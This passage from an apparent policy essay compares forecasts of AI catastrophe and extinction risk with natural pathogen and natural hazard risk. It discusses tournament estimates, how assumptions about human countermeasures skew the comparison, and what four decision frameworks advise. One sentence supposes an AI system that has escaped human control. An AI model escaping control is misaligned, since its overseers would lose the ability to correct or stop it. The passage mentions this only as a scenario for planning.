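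For disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity, the quality of the evidence can change which risk ranks higher. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing one by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance. If they overestimated AI by a factor of 2.2, or underestimated natural pathogens by as much, natural pathogens are the greater risk. Someone unsure whether to accept their AI figure or assume zero risk would have to give their figure a weight of at least 47% to keep AI ranked higher, whereas 3.2% was enough in the extinction trade.

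Historical records of epidemics do not settle the order either. For a smaller disaster, a natural pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years, tournament teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which Williams notes implies a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.63%, about a sixth of that, and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%, more than a third. Most forecasters went below the historical rate because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to save many lives.

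If the superforecasters' 1% for the larger disaster includes a similar sixfold cut, replacing that cut with the experts' smaller one would raise the estimate to about 2.2%, slightly above the superforecasters' AI figure. A plausible change to one judgement about medicine would then be enough to reverse the ranking. The biorisk experts evidently did not reason this way, since their estimate for the larger disaster was only 0.85%.

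The groups also disagreed about whether natural or engineered pathogens were more dangerous. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and engineered ones a 0.8% chance, while the biorisk experts gave them 0.85% and 3%. A government that moved money from AI to engineered pandemics because it considered the AI estimate too subjective would still be relying on a subjective estimate.

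The AI experts' 12% for a catastrophe on this scale is far enough above 1% that even a fairly large bias would not change the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts gave a median of 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The ranking is therefore close if progress is slow and much clearer if it is rapid.

### What the estimates assume people will do

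A natural hazard rate usually leaves out human countermeasures, while an AI risk estimate usually includes a guess about them. This creates the baseline problem, in which the two figures describe different situations even if they cover the same outcome and period.

Because people build AI, forecasters have to assume some level of safety effort. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would block or limit an AI system's initial release on safety grounds.

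Suppose the risk from AI is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that they will act. The forecast is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If governments read the 1.9% forecast and do nothing because the danger seems too small, the risk becomes 10%. The forecast was reasonable, but governments cannot learn from it what would happen if they ignored it.

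When AI's extinction risk is weighed against the natural extinction risk it could remove, the mismatch makes AI look slightly better than it should. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't count any protection that modern technology gives against natural hazards, so removing those hazards probably brings less benefit than the bound implies. The tournament's figure for natural pathogens does account for medicine, which makes it more comparable to the AI figure but less like a measured rate.

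Williams says future tournaments could ask for the risk under several policies. Ord's two totals, with and without a serious response, are a rough version of this. A table that used the same assumption for every hazard would remove much of the baseline problem, though the AI entries would still be judgements.

### Total risk and the effect of a policy

A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and the total risk may be a poor guide to this. A programme that cut the 1% risk from natural pathogens by a fifth would remove 0.2 percentage points, while one that cut the 2.13% risk from AI by a twentieth would remove only about 0.11. At the same cost, the first would be the better choice, even though AI is the larger risk.

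The tournament participants seem to have treated which risk is greater and where to put extra resources as separate questions. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. But Hadshar reports that when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of these dangers, they gave nuclear weapons the most. They may have thought that AI safety was short of money at the time, so an extra dollar would do more there.

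For extinction, the gap between the totals is so large that differences in how much policies reduce each risk are less likely to reverse the order. A perfect natural hazard programme would remove all of the natural risk, which is at most 0.012% per century on the *Homo* bound. An AI programme would do better if it cut the AI risk by more than 3.2% on the superforecasters' figure, or by more than 0.4% on the experts' figure. But the evidence that an AI programme works at all may be as weak as the evidence about the danger, and the discounts for the two doubts multiply. Someone who gave the superforecasters' figure a 20% weight, and expected the programme to cut the risk by a tenth, would count on a reduction of only 2% of 0.38%, or about 0.008%. That is less than the perfect natural hazard programme would remove, though no real programme could come close to perfection.

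The 2026 panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was eight percentage points higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow-progress one. A law that slowed AI down might not lower the risk by the full eight points, because progress could also be slow for reasons that affect the risk in other ways, such as AI proving harder to build than people expected.

The same distinction applies to a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system. If its rivals would build a similar system anyway, the company is responsible for only part of the total risk. Suppose its participation raised the chance of extinction from 3% to 3.1%. The added 0.1 percentage points would still be eight times the natural risk that AI could remove in a century. The company would also have to show that its participation made that protection more likely, since its rivals' systems might provide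 it too.

### What the four views advise

| View | Accept an AI risk to remove natural extinction risk? | Spend on AI or natural pandemics to prevent disasters that kill over 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for all credences | No, unless the mean estimate of the added AI risk is below the natural risk removed | Whichever programme removes more risk for the money, with research first if it could change the order |
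| Keep AI estimates out | The trade has no justified AI figure to support it, and a ban on AI has none either | Pandemic defences, plus AI measures that help even if the risk is negligible |
| Ranges of probability | No under the worst-case rule, but the permissive rules may allow it | Either under the permissive rules if the ranges overlap |
| Graded evidence and robust plans | No, because asteroid surveys and food stocks give some protection without the gamble | Measures that help against both, such as disease surveillance and stronger hospitals |

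None of the four views supports the trade on the main estimates, but the ranges view comes closest to permitting it. If the range for AI runs from one in a million to 10%, E-admissibility and maximality allow a government to accept the trade, because the AI risk might be lower than the natural risk. As in the choice between two programmes, the advice depends on how many low AI estimates the government keeps in its range.

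Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the calculation, since they reject every existing estimate of extinction risk from AI. Their objection also counts against a developer who appeals to natural hazards, because the developer must be confident that the AI risk is below about 1 in 8,300. They differ most from defenders of a single scale over policy. Someone who gives even a little weight to the 3% estimate has a reason to consider restricting AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

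In the pandemic case, the disagreement is mostly about money. Disease surveillance is justified to some extent under all four views, because it helps against both natural outbreaks and a pathogen that someone designed with AI. It would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control. To prepare for that, a government must pay for measures that may prove unnecessary, and the four views differ on how much evidence it should have first.

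A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies that help even if AI risk is negligible should also have to help if it is high. Applying both tests would rule out some expensive restrictions and some kinds of inaction.
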